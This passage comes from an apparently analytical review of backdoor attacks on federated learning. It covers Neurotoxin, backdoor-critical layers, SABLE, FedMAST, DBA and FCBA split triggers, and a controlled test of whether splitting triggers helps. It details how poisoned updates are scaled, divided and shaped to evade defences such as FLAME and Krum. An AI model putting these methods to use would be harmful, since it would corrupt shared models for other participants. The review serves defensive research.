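- Marking too many weights leaves the attacker too little room. For the skin-colour phrases, after an 80-round attack, marking 45% of the weights cut the lifespan from 78 rounds to one.
- Neurotoxin gave little benefit on GPT-2, a much larger language model, because the standard backdoor was already easy to plant and slow to fade.
- Weak noise at the server cut Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41, and the standard attack's from 17 to 13. Noise disturbs all weights equally, so it removes some of the advantage of quiet ones.

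A server could also apply only the largest entries of the combined update, which are the ones Neurotoxin avoids. Zhang and colleagues found that this defence weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

### Selected layers

A backdoor may depend on only a few of a neural network's layers. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that changes only those layers. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends a similar method.

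The attacker first trains a benign model and a backdoored one. It then replaces one layer of the backdoored model at a time with the benign version and records how far attack success falls. In this invented example, the backdoored model starts at 95%:

| Layer replaced | Attack success afterwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 1 point |
| 2 | 92% | 3 points |
| 3 | 88% | 7 points |
| 4 | 35% | 60 points |
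| 5 | 65% | 30 points |

The attacker then copies backdoored layers into the benign model, starting with the layer that caused the largest drop, until the model reaches a chosen share of the original attack success. If that share is 80%, the target here is 76%. If layer 4 alone gives 55% and layers 4 and 5 together give 82%, these two are the backdoor-critical layers.

Layers copied into another model often work badly there, because they were trained to receive different inputs. In the Layer Smoothing Attack, Foroughi and colleagues therefore train the copied layers a little further while holding the rest fixed. For the other layers, the attacker submits an average of models that its compromised clients trained without the backdoor.

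They tested the attack with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and ten clients per round. This table shows how FLAME treated the updates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and the attack success in the best run:

| Attack | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates accepted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (plain data poisoning) | 5.6% | 74.9% | 7.2% |
| 2024 layer attack | 57.0% | 63.9% | 82.1% |
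| Layer Smoothing Attack | 89.5% | 58.6% | 97.0% |

FLAME accepted the smoothed malicious updates more often than the honest ones, likely because the averaged benign layers look more typical than any single honest client's layers.

The improvement over the 2024 attack is less consistent. With FLAME, the two attacks' success rates differ by only half a percentage point on VGG-19, a larger network, and by less than one point on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. These rates come from each attack's best run, so they don't show how much the results vary between runs.

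Experiments by Foroughi and colleagues show that these backdoors can evade some defences. The paper also calls the backdoors persistent, but doesn't measure what happens after the attackers leave. A change to a few layers could last or fade quickly during benign training, depending on how much honest clients need to change those layers.

### Optimised and natural triggers

The attacker can also adjust the pixels of an artificial trigger patch by gradient descent, as it does the weights. *A3FL* (2023) adjusts the trigger against a simulated global model that is trained to unlearn it, to find a pattern that still works after benign training.

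The attacker can't do this with natural triggers such as sunglasses, because a person is either wearing them or not. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, therefore keep the trigger fixed and optimise how the model responds to it. Their attack, SABLE, uses an image-editing model to add sunglasses to photographs of faces, or a small blue cap above a stop sign.

The malicious client minimises

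L = L_class + λ_sep L_sep + λ_reg L_reg

L_class rewards correct answers on clean images and the attacker's answer on edited ones. L_reg penalises distance from the global model, like the stealth penalties described earlier. L_sep compares the clean and edited versions of the same photograph:

L_sep = max(0, δ − ‖φ(clean) − φ(edited)‖²)

φ is the output of the second-to-last layer, and δ is a required separation. If δ is 1 and the squared distance is 0.4, the penalty is 0.6. Once the distance reaches 1, the penalty disappears. The two photographs differ only in the sunglasses, so this teaches the model to respond to those and ignore the face and background. SABLE also limits changes to weights that matter for clean data, an idea it takes from Neurotoxin.

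In the main experiment, eight clients, each with 1,000 photographs, trained a ResNet-18 to recognise hair colour. Two of the clients were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. The backdoor made the model classify hair as black when a photograph showed sunglasses. The comparison attack trained on the same kind of mixed data but used no extra terms or scaling.

| Server's rule | Attack success without the extra terms | SABLE |
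|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0% | 86.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1% | 84.5% |
| FLAME | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| FilterFL | 62.1% | 87.8% |

The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging, and FilterFL is meant to identify and exclude updates that carry a backdoor. SABLE made a large difference against Multi-Krum and FilterFL but essentially none against FLAME. The gap under plain averaging is smaller than the variation between runs.

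Herath and colleagues show that the extra loss terms help the attack against some defences when a quarter of the clients are malicious. They also conclude that tests with artificial patches underestimate the threat from natural triggers, but their experiments don't show this directly because they didn't run the same attack with a patch.

SABLE was measured while the malicious clients were still participating, so its persistence after they leave is also unknown. Its natural trigger could make the backdoor fade faster. If honest clients have photographs of blond people in sunglasses, their training works against the backdoor, as it did when Wang and colleagues gave some of the rare aeroplane images to honest clients.

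### Persistence without stealth

Zhang and colleagues found that Neurotoxin made backdoors last up to six times as long, but it does not hide the attacker from a server with a strong enough defence. In the 2026 study *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, a server using the study's own defence, FedMAST, rejected every malicious Neurotoxin update but accepted 3.5% of those from constrain-and-scale.

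The four-weight example suggests why. Benign updates have more than 99% of their squared length in weights A and B, and a Neurotoxin update has none there. Avoiding those weights protects the backdoor from benign training, but it also makes the update unusual to a server that checks which weights clients change.

Neurotoxin can still pass other checks. Zhang and colleagues report that it evaded a detector that flags updates it reconstructs badly. In the FedMAST study, it achieved 94.4% attack success against the trimmed mean. However, the study didn't test the same backdoor without Neurotoxin, so its results don't show whether Neurotoxin made the backdoor easier to detect or just failed to hide it.

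Edge-case backdoors use rare inputs, which helps them last, but in one study Krum still rejected the version that only poisoned the training data. The attacker needed projected gradient descent to get past it.

### FedMAST and the claim that the footprint moves

FedMAST assumes that an attacker who hides one sign of a backdoor will reveal another. For example, an attacker might keep the whole update short but concentrate the change in a late layer. A server that checks both the update's total length and the length of the change in that layer would have a better chance of catching the attack.

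For each update, FedMAST calculates 22 features, including its length, its direction and how the change is divided among layers. It expresses each as a distance z from the round's median, in units of the typical spread. It then scores the update in three ways:

- how far its features are from those of the other updates in the round
- how unusual four chosen pairs of features are together, using √(z_a² + z_b²)
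- how far it is from updates that the server accepted in the past

If two features are each 2.5 units from the median, their combined score is 3.5, so a limit of 3 would catch the pair but neither feature alone. FedMAST normally rejects an update that fails at least two of these three tests.

A separate test tracks each client over time using singular values, which describe how concentrated a layer's change is in a few directions. It keeps a running average of signed deviations, so an honest client's deviations mostly cancel out while a small deviation that always has the same sign remains visible.

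The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and ran for 200 rounds with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. FedMAST started with a record of 50 rounds known to be free of attacks. The developers also adapted the 2024 layer attack into CovertLayers, which blends the malicious layers with benign ones, adds noise to the other layers, turns the update towards the benign average and adjusts its length. The attacker trains its own models to estimate what benign updates look like.

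This table shows the four attacks most relevant here. Attack success is the average over the last 100 rounds.

| Attack | Malicious clients per round | Success against another defence | Success against FedMAST | Malicious updates FedMAST accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 94.4% (trimmed mean) | 1.1% | 0% |
| 2024 layer attack | 1 | 100.0% (Multi-Krum) | 1.0% | 0% |
| Layer-wise gradient alignment | 3 | 94.7% (FLAME) | 1.6% | 7.7% |
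| CovertLayers | 1 | 26.2% (FLAME) | 0.95% | 0% |

Layer-wise gradient alignment, a 2025 attack that matches the direction of benign updates layer by layer, gives the best support for the footprint claim. Each of FedMAST's three main tests flagged under 2% of the attack's updates, but the test that follows clients over time flagged 89%. Without that test, attack success rose from 1.2% to 24.1% during the attack.

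CovertLayers gives weaker support. If the footprint had moved, the signs that the attacker tried to suppress should have faded while others grew. The test over time did flag more updates, 51.5% compared with 28% for the original layer attack. But the three main tests still flagged nearly all the updates, so the attacker did not hide the original signs. This may be partly because CovertLayers relaxes its disguise whenever the backdoor becomes too weak.

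CovertLayers also doesn't train against FedMAST's test over time. FedMAST's developers leave that attack to future work and haven't tested attackers who change identity to erase their history. When they raised the number of gradient-alignment attackers to five of the ten clients in a round, attack success averaged 8.2% and was 14.3% in the final round.

FedMAST also depends partly on its starting record. In a test without one, the server accepted malicious updates in the first two rounds, and attack success reached about 20%. The server then rejected all 98 malicious updates that followed. FedMAST examines individual updates, so secure aggregation would prevent a server from using it in this form.

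All of these results come from FedMAST's developers, who also designed the adapted attack, and their paper reports no outside replication. Their experiments are, however, an independent test of Neurotoxin and the 2024 layer attack, both of which worked well against older defences. The developers have released their code, so others can check the results. One reason to check is that FedMAST's model, which has about 270,000 weights, scores around 94–96% on CIFAR-10, while the original ResNet paper (He and colleagues, 2015) reported about 91% for a centrally trained network of that size.

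## Dividing the attack among several clients

Most of the attacks so far need only one malicious client in a round. An attacker who controls several can have them all do the same thing or can divide the work. Lian and colleagues sorted 19 studies of such attacks partly by what the clients divide. In simplified form, the options are:

| What the clients divide | What each client does | Trigger in its training data |
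|---|---|---|
| A scaled update | Sends part of one large update | Complete |
| A trigger | Trains on its own piece | One piece |
| Targets | Trains its own trigger towards its own label | Complete, but different for each client |
| Roles | Plants the same backdoor with a different intensity | Usually complete |

Researchers call all of these "distributed backdoors", but clients can collude without splitting the trigger. Lian and colleagues found coordinated clients but no established split of the trigger in five of the 19 studies. In one of the five, CollaPois, the malicious clients share a single backdoored model.

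A split trigger also needs little collusion. The attackers can agree on the pieces once and never communicate again.

### One scaled update from several clients

Averaging adds up the updates, so the result depends only on their sum. If k attackers send the updates u₁ to u_k in the same round, they replace the model with X as long as

u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k = γ(X − G)

The simplest division gives each attacker an equal share, which means a scaling factor of γ/k. In the one-weight example, the attackers need a total deviation of 30 to raise the weight from 0.50 to 0.80:

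| Attackers in the round | Scaling factor each | Deviation each | New global weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 20 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 1 | 0.80 |

With 30 attackers, each update just fits the clipping limit of 1 used earlier.

In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction task, five malicious clients in a round of 100 could give the global model 50% backdoor accuracy with updates of normal length. But to average five clients per round, an attacker has to control 5% of all clients, or about 4,200 of the 83,293 Reddit users. That is far more than the roughly eight clients in the main result for repeated model replacement.

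The shares don't have to be identical. For example, suppose two attackers need to move two weights by a total of (6, 0):

| Division | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Length of each | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical halves | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Halves with a cancelling part | (3, 3) | (3, −3) | 4.2 | 0 |

Identical halves are as short as possible but would look suspicious to a server that compares clients. The updates in the second pair are at right angles, as benign updates nearly were in the 2018 measurements, but each is 41% longer than an identical half. No division can avoid the length limit completely, because at least one of k updates must have at least 1/k of the total length.

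Dividing the update among several clients hides nothing more under secure aggregation, but it helps the attacker if each client has to prove that its update's norm is within a limit.

The attackers also have to know how many of them the server has picked, or they will send too much or too little, so they have to communicate during training.

### DBA, step by step

In 2020, Xie and colleagues proposed splitting the trigger itself. On MNIST, their distributed backdoor attack (DBA) works like this:

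1. The attackers choose a complete trigger, four white bars near the top-left corner of the image, and a target label, the digit 2. Each bar is one pixel high and four pixels wide.
2. Each of four malicious clients takes one bar as its piece. It adds the bar to 20 of the 64 images in each training batch and relabels those images as 2.
3. Each client trains on these mixed batches and submits its update, with or without scaling.
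4. The server averages the updates as usual.
5. To use the backdoor, the attacker puts all four bars on an image.

No client has trained on an image with all four bars, so the complete trigger appears only at test time.

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on four data sets:

| Data set | Clients | Attackers | One piece | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAN | 51 | 3 | Two fields of a loan record | "Does not meet the credit policy. Status: Fully Paid" |
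| MNIST | 100 | 4 | A bar of 4 × 1 pixels | The digit 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 4 | A bar of 6 × 1 pixels | Bird |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100 | 4 | A bar of 10 × 2 pixels | Bullfrog |

The 1.8 million records in LOAN come from Lending Club, a US lender, and are divided among clients by state. The model predicts a loan's status from 91 features. The trigger uses six fields that normally have little influence on the prediction, such as the number of bankruptcies on record. Each attacker sets two of these fields slightly above their highest values in the data.

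### Repeated and single-shot results

Xie and colleagues compared DBA with an attack in which one attacker trains on the complete trigger. They tested both attacks with the complete trigger, excluding test examples that already belonged to the target class.

In the repeated design, the attackers sent unscaled updates, and all of them took part in every round, which a real attacker can't count on. Benign clients filled the rest of the ten places in each round. DBA had higher attack success than the lone attacker on all four data sets. The complete trigger also worked better than any single piece, even though no client had trained on it. DBA kept its advantage when the researchers used the letters of a logo or the parts of a pair of glasses as pieces.

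In the single-shot design, each attacker sent one update scaled by 100. On MNIST, the four DBA attackers did this in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the lone attacker did it in round 18. Both attacks had high success rates immediately afterwards. After 50 rounds, DBA still succeeded on 89% of triggered images, compared with 21% for the lone attacker.

In this experiment, the server's settings make a factor of 100 enough for full replacement, so each DBA attacker nearly overwrites the global model. The earlier pieces can survive because each attacker starts from the current global model, which already contains them, and adds its own.

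This also explains why the attackers take turns. If all four submit in the same round, they overshoot by a factor of about four. Xie and colleagues found that this ruined the main task and made the attack perform poorly on every data set. Long gaps between the attackers also reduced success on LOAN and MNIST, where the model could forget the early pieces. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, gaps of one to 50 rounds made little difference.

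The positions of the pieces also mattered. The attack did badly when the researchers put the four bars in the four corners of the image. They suspected that convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of the image, could not connect pieces so far apart. However, Lian and colleagues later succeeded with this layout. When the bars touched, the attack worked on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but the backdoor faded faster.

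### What the comparison holds equal

Xie and colleagues matched the total number of trigger pixels across the two attacks. In one MNIST batch, the lone attacker has 20 poisoned images with 16 trigger pixels each, or 320 pixels. The four DBA attackers together have 80 poisoned images with four trigger pixels each, also 320. Over the whole experiment, DBA used 96% to 99% as much trigger material as the lone attacker, depending on the data set.

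DBA uses no more trigger pixels than the centralized attack, but on the image data sets it gets about four times as many poisoned images and malicious updates. Researchers dispute whether its advantage comes from dividing the attack among clients or from these extra resources.

### DBA against RFA and FoolsGold

Xie and colleagues ran the repeated attack against two defences. RFA, the rule based on the geometric median, reduces the influence of distant updates. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients that keep sending similar updates.

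DBA outperformed the lone attacker against RFA on all four data sets. On Tiny-ImageNet, the lone attacker failed for at least 80 rounds while DBA succeeded. Against FoolsGold on MNIST, DBA reached 91.55% success in round 30, compared with 2.91% for the lone attacker. On LOAN, FoolsGold couldn't separate malicious from benign updates, and the backdoor succeeded quickly.

An appendix gives the average distances and weights behind these results:

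| Data set | RFA distance, each DBA attacker | RFA distance, lone attacker | FoolsGold weight, DBA attackers combined | FoolsGold weight, lone attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAN | 0.71–0.75 | 0.81 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| MNIST | 1.03–1.48 | 2.57 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 148–175 | 196 | 1.82 | 0.79 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 43–397 | 431 | 2.35 | 0.99 |

The RFA distances are reasonable evidence that DBA is stealthier on MNIST, where the lone attacker's update was about twice as far from the median. On LOAN, the difference is much smaller than the variation of about 0.5 in the measurements.

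The FoolsGold weights don't support the claim of stealth. On MNIST, FoolsGold gave the lone attacker full weight, so the defence can't explain why that attack failed. Each of the four DBA attackers also had almost full weight. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, FoolsGold gave the average DBA attacker less weight than the lone attacker. Xie and colleagues attribute the low weights to the shared target label, and DBA's success to the attackers' larger combined weight.

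On every data set, the lone attacker failed against both Multi-Krum and Bulyan, a stricter rule based on Krum. DBA did better against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but against Bulyan only on CIFAR-10.

### The explanation for DBA's success

Xie and colleagues argue that each piece is a weak trigger, which helps the malicious updates pass as normal, while the pieces together are enough to activate the backdoor. As evidence, they use Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that influence a model's prediction. In one example, the attacked model still classified a handwritten 4 correctly when the image had only one of the trigger's four bars, whichever one it was, and the highlighted area hardly changed. With all four bars, the model classified the 4 as a 2, and the highlighted area moved to the corner with the trigger.

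They also distilled the LOAN models into decision trees and scored each feature's importance from 0 to 100. The six trigger fields scored between 1 and 8 in the clean model and between 89 and 98 in the attacked one.

Both tests show that the model has learned to use the trigger. But a successful attack with an undivided trigger should have a similar effect, and Xie and colleagues don't run these tests on a model attacked that way. The results are therefore better evidence of how the backdoor works than of why dividing the trigger would help.

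### FCBA: fourteen subsets of four pieces

*Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) extends DBA with the full combination backdoor attack (FCBA). FCBA uses each single piece of the trigger and every larger combination except the full set. Four pieces give 14 subsets (four singles, six pairs and four triples), and m pieces give 2^m − 2.

Each subset of trigger pieces goes to a different malicious client, which sends one scaled update. For example, one client might train on pieces 1 and 2 together, and another on pieces 2, 3 and 4 together. The complete trigger again appears only at test time.

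The developers compared FCBA with DBA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs from which they kept the 16 largest classes. This table shows attack success after 120 benign rounds:

| Data set | FCBA | DBA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GTSRB | 57.8% | 0.95% |

They matched trigger pixels here too. On MNIST, FCBA used 14 clients, each poisoning three images per batch with an average of two trigger pieces per image, for a total of 84 pieces. DBA also used 84 pieces, with four clients each poisoning 21 images per batch with one piece per image. FCBA therefore used half as many poisoned images but sent three and a half times as many malicious updates.

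In an appendix, the developers tested whether the extra updates explained the result. When they spread DBA's trigger pixels over 14 rounds instead of four, with the same four clients, the backdoor lasted longer. Using 14 clients for those rounds had no consistent additional effect. They conclude that both the combinations and the extra rounds improve persistence, so the combinations account for only part of the gap between FCBA and DBA.

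The FCBA paper suggests that combinations of trigger pieces teach the model how the pieces relate to one another. As evidence, it presents two-dimensional t-SNE maps in which clean and triggered images stay apart for longer after FCBA than after DBA. This evidence is weak because t-SNE doesn't preserve distances reliably.

The number of malicious clients FCBA needs also grows quickly with the number of pieces. Five pieces would require 30 malicious clients and six would require 62. An attacker with fewer clients has to use fewer pieces or leave out some combinations.

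### Overlapping shares

Splitting a trigger among clients creates the risk that the server never selects one of them, in which case that client's piece never reaches the model. Lian and colleagues describe SSRDBA, an attack that protects against this by giving the clients overlapping shares of the trigger.

With four pieces and two pieces per client, the shares could be:

| Client | Pieces |
|---|---|
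| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 2 and 3 |
| C | 3 and 4 |
| D | 4 and 1 |

Any three of these clients cover the whole trigger. Two are enough if they are opposite each other, such as A and C, but A and B leave out piece 4. If n clients each hold m neighbouring pieces of an n-piece trigger, any n − m + 1 of them cover it, so all n must take part when each holds only one piece.

The existing experiments are a poor test of this benefit. According to Lian and colleagues, SSRDBA's evaluation used small settings in which the server selected every client, so no piece of the attack was ever left out because its client wasn't selected.

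SATA, another attack in their review, addresses the same problem during local training by having each client associate its own piece with the others. Its success rate was reportedly still 86.7% after 100 benign rounds, but this was the best of three runs.

### Fractal pieces

Wang, Shen and Lam (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Threats*, argue that splitting an ordinary trigger weakens it, so attackers have to poison more data to compensate. Their attack, FTDBA, tries to make each piece stronger by using the Koch curve, a jagged line made of four copies of itself, each a third of the original size. A piece of this curve has the same shape as the whole, so it might activate similar features in the model.

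They report 92.3% attack success on CIFAR-10 with 1,120 poisoned images, compared with 78.5% for DBA with 1,795. That would be 62.4% as many images, a 37.6% reduction. But elsewhere they call this a 62.4% reduction and give 1,250 as the number of images needed for 92.3% success.

The theory has more serious problems. One theorem gives the strength of each fractal piece as the complete trigger's strength divided by the number of pieces and multiplied by a factor ψ. For the Koch curve, the formula for ψ gives 0.69, not the paper's 0.95. With 16 pieces, as in the experiments, each fractal piece would have 4.3% of the complete trigger's strength. The paper's bound for ordinary pieces allows up to 10.9%, so this theorem doesn't show that fractal pieces are stronger. The later calculation of how many fewer images the attacker needs uses a different, more favourable formula for the same quantity.

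It is also unclear whether FTDBA divides the trigger. In the proof, each client has one of the four small copies, but in the printed algorithm, each client combines all four, which reproduces the complete curve with slightly altered angles. If the experiments followed the algorithm, each client trained on a distorted version of the complete trigger, and the comparison with DBA provides little evidence about fractal pieces.

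The altered angles are meant to hide the curve's regularity. A detector that looks for unusual frequencies in the image caught 41.2% of cases without them and 12.3% with them, compared with 35.1% for DBA. The fractal shape alone therefore seems to make the trigger easier to detect than DBA's, and the stealth comes from altering the angles.

### Coordinated updates with one complete trigger

Other groups of attackers share one complete trigger and coordinate what they submit. In CoBA (2025), the malicious clients optimise the trigger together and constrain their models. Lian and colleagues report testing against 15 defences and a success rate of more than 60% after 100 benign rounds. The attackers controlled 20% of the clients, so a round of ten clients would typically include two of them. This is a much stronger attacker than one who controls a few phones among thousands.

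IoT CBA shortens each attacker's update but keeps the sum of the updates the same. In the two-weight example, the updates (3, 3) and (3, −3) would both move towards (3, 0). Cooperative DBA combines a split trigger with rotated and scaled updates designed to evade FLAME, so it fits more than one row of the first table.

These methods are meant to evade checks on individual updates. They are less effective when the server tests the combined model, because the updates still add up to the same sum and so affect that model in the same way. They can also require the attackers to exchange information every round and take part at the same time, whereas DBA's attackers only have to agree on the pieces beforehand.

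### Attackers who do not cooperate

Several attackers may also target the same model without working together. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a recommendation model jointly with its competitors and tries to promote its own products. In their 2024 experiments, up to eight attackers each had their own trigger and target class.

When these attackers struck ten rounds apart, each replacement largely erased the previous backdoor. DBA's pieces did not have this problem on CIFAR-10, even with gaps of up to 50 rounds. Independent attackers have no reason to preserve one another's work, but DBA's attackers all train towards the same label, so a later attacker may reinforce what an earlier one taught the model.

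Interference also appeared when the attackers sent unscaled updates in every round. The table compares the average success of eight simultaneous attackers with the average for the same triggers used one at a time:

| Data set | One attacker | Eight attackers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2% | 84.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.9% | 76.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 94.3% | 0.02% |

On three data sets, most of the backdoors could coexist. But if all eight attackers took part in each round of ten clients, as the design implies, only two clients per round were benign, so these figures are weak evidence about a few independent attackers in a large system.

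The weakest of the eight triggers, a vertical line 24 pixels high, succeeded 27.2% of the time on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its shape is hard for the model to detect, but shape can't be the whole explanation, because every trigger reached at least 74% success on CIFAR-10 when its attacker worked alone.

They also tried a faster version with 100 attack rounds, in which each of the eight attackers used a scaling factor of 100/8, or 12.5. Average success was about 90% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only 9% on CIFAR-10 and zero on Tiny-ImageNet. This design isn't fully non-cooperative, because each attacker has to know the number of attackers to choose the right factor. Attackers unaware of one another might each use the full factor and overshoot.

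## Whether splitting the trigger makes the attack stronger

Xie and colleagues took DBA's results as evidence that splitting a trigger makes the backdoor stronger and longer-lasting. Their argument runs:

1. Four attackers with one piece each have higher attack success than one attacker with the complete trigger.
2. The two attacks differ only in the splitting of the trigger.
3. Therefore splitting the trigger raises attack success.

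The 2020 experiments support the first step, but the second is false because DBA also has more attackers, who send more malicious updates. Its higher success could come from the split, the extra attackers, or both.

To isolate the effect of splitting the trigger, a researcher has to keep the same four attackers and change only whether each one trains on a piece of the trigger or the complete trigger. According to a footnote in the 2020 paper, an attacker can put the complete trigger into several clients' data, but the experiments give it to only one client.

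### Later studies kept the same comparison

*More is Better (Mostly)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied DBA to networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. In the main experiments, two or three of five clients each inserted their own small subgraph into their training data, while in the comparison attack one client inserted all the subgraphs together. The distributed attack did better in almost every case, but it again had more attackers.

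They also gave all the attackers the same subgraph, which made the attack no stronger than giving them different ones. This test kept the number of attackers fixed, but the attackers shared one piece of the trigger rather than the complete trigger, so it also doesn't show whether splitting the trigger makes the attack stronger.

By 2025, new work was building on the claim that distributed backdoors succeed more often than centralized ones. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) open *DBA-DFL* with this claim, then adapt distributed backdoors to systems without a central server.

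Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 attack studies, with a search that ran up to 5 November 2026, and found none that compares a split trigger with a complete trigger used by the same attackers. They couldn't get the full text of eight other relevant reports, so those may include an exception. The nearest test they cite is *BackFed*, which gave both attacks the same share of malicious clients and found the split trigger weaker.

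They also examined 15 peer-reviewed papers from 2021 to 2025 that use DBA as a baseline. Eleven propose defences and four propose attacks. Four of the 15 don't report how many clients ran DBA, and eight don't specify whether those clients took part in every round or waited for the server to select them. One paper deliberately runs a complete-trigger attack with the same number of attackers, but it doesn't present this as a comparison with DBA.

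According to Lian and colleagues, none of the 15 papers tests whether single pieces of the trigger work, but *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) may be an exception. An appendix lists attack success using individual clients' triggers for both DBA and the paper's own attack, F3BA. Those tests used plain averaging, so none of the 15 papers checks whether single pieces still work under a defence.

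### Separating the attackers from the split

Lian and colleagues ran the missing comparison themselves. They call each version of the attack an arm:

- **Arm A:** one attacker trains on the complete trigger.
- **Arm B:** four attackers all train on the complete trigger.
- **Arm C:** the same four attackers train on one piece each, as in DBA.
- **Arm A4:** one attacker with the complete trigger submits four malicious updates. This arm appears only in the test of DBA's scaled attack.

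The difference between B and A is the effect of adding attackers, and the difference between C and B is the effect of splitting the trigger among them.

B and C still differ, because an image with one piece has only a quarter of the trigger pixels. Lian and colleagues therefore match attacks in two ways. Two attacks are update-matched if they have the same number of malicious updates, the same number of poisoned images behind those updates and the same total weight in the server's averages. They are pixel-matched if they have the same number of malicious updates and the same total number of trigger pixels.

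For pixel matching, they add an arm called B-q4, in which the four attackers put the complete trigger on a quarter as many images. This is how the arms compare on Fashion-MNIST, counting one training batch from each attacker:

| Arm | Attackers | Trigger pixels per poisoned image | Poisoned images | Trigger pixels in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 16 | 20 | 320 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 80 | 1,280 |
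| C | 4 | 4 | 80 | 320 |
| B-q4 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 320 |

Arms A and C have the same number of trigger pixels, which is why the 2020 comparison looked fair.

No design can match B and C on both updates and pixels while the split leaves each image with fewer trigger pixels. Matching on updates is more useful to an attacker, because adding the other twelve pixels to an image takes no extra effort, whereas taking over another client is hard. Matching on pixels helps explain the results, because it tests whether a split trigger does worse only because the model trains on fewer trigger pixels.

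The main experiment used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. It trained a small convolutional network (CNN) and a simpler fully connected network (MLP) on each of the first two datasets, and ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. The attackers sent unscaled updates, and the server either selected them like any other clients for 200 rounds or included them in every round for 20 rounds. Another 100 rounds without an attack followed.

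The arms of each comparison shared the same clients, data and selection sequence, so the researchers could subtract one arm's result from another's. They repeated each comparison with five seeds, the starting numbers for a program's random choices. The study comprises 875 runs, and the researchers replaced 20 of the original ones that crashed.

### More attackers, or more pieces?

This table shows attack success after the 100 benign rounds when the server selected the attackers at random:

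| Data set and network | A: one attacker, complete trigger | B: four attackers, complete trigger | C: four attackers, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 81.6% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| MNIST, CNN | 18.4% | 67.3% | 29.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 62.3% | 96.1% | 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN | 19.0% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 17.2% | 53.2% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 23.7% | 60.8% | 44.3% |

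Most of C's advantage over A comes from the extra attackers. C beats A in every row, which would suggest that splitting helps if B were left out. But B, in which the same four attackers use the complete trigger, beats C in four of the six rows and is only slightly behind in the other two.

Adding attackers raised the success rate in every seed across all 30 combinations of settings and measurement times that Lian and colleagues tested. The average gain ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The largest gains came from a test with 14 attackers, while the largest gain with four was 64.6 points. The smallest came from a test in which the lone attacker already succeeded about 92% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

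These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Lian and colleagues tuned the number of local training passes for arm B but not for the lone attacker. That tuning is unlikely to explain a difference that appears in every seed and reaches tens of points.

The number of passes mattered even more for the split trigger. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, arm B needed only two passes, so all the arms got two. With the small CNNs, this was often too little training for arm C to plant any backdoor, so C looked far worse than B. Lian and colleagues then reran both arms with more passes. The table shows C's success minus B's, in percentage points, after 100 benign rounds:

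| Local passes by the attackers | MNIST, CNN | Fashion-MNIST, CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −38.3 | −54.0 |
| 4 | −2.4 | +0.7 |
| 6 | +8.7 | +4.9 |

The apparent harm from splitting therefore came mostly from the attackers' training settings. Lian and colleagues report that, with the best number of passes for each arm on these networks, splitting changed attack success by −16.5 to +18.5 points across all the tests with equal tuning.

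The tuning was not fully equal in some of those tests. The two extremes come from CIFAR-10 with VGG-11 and from a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. In both cases, the researchers chose six passes for B and used the same number for C without a separate search. The +18.5 also comes from a layout of the pieces that DBA's developers did not recommend. With DBA's usual layout, the largest gain was 12.5 points.

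Pixel matching reduces the split trigger's disadvantage. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, C was 5.8 points ahead of B-q4 at the end of the attack and 1.5 points behind after 100 benign rounds. C was well behind on Fashion-MNIST with the small CNN, but that test used only two passes. Splitting has no consistent benefit under either kind of matching when the pieces are close together.

### DBA's scaled attack

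Lian and colleagues also reproduced the version of DBA in which each attacker sends one scaled update. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the four attackers sent their updates one at a time, in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. In arm A, the lone attacker sent one update in round 7, and in arm A4 it sent one in each of the four rounds.

Every arm reached 90–98% success after the last malicious update. The differences appeared during the next 100 benign rounds:

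| Comparison | Difference in attack success after 100 benign rounds |
|---|---|
| Four attackers with pieces (C) minus one attacker, once (A) | +8.5 points |
| Four attackers with the complete trigger (B) minus one attacker, once (A) | +22.8 points |
| Four attackers with the complete trigger (B) minus one attacker, four times (A4) | +6.1 points |
| Four attackers with pieces (C) minus four with the complete trigger (B) | −12.8 points |

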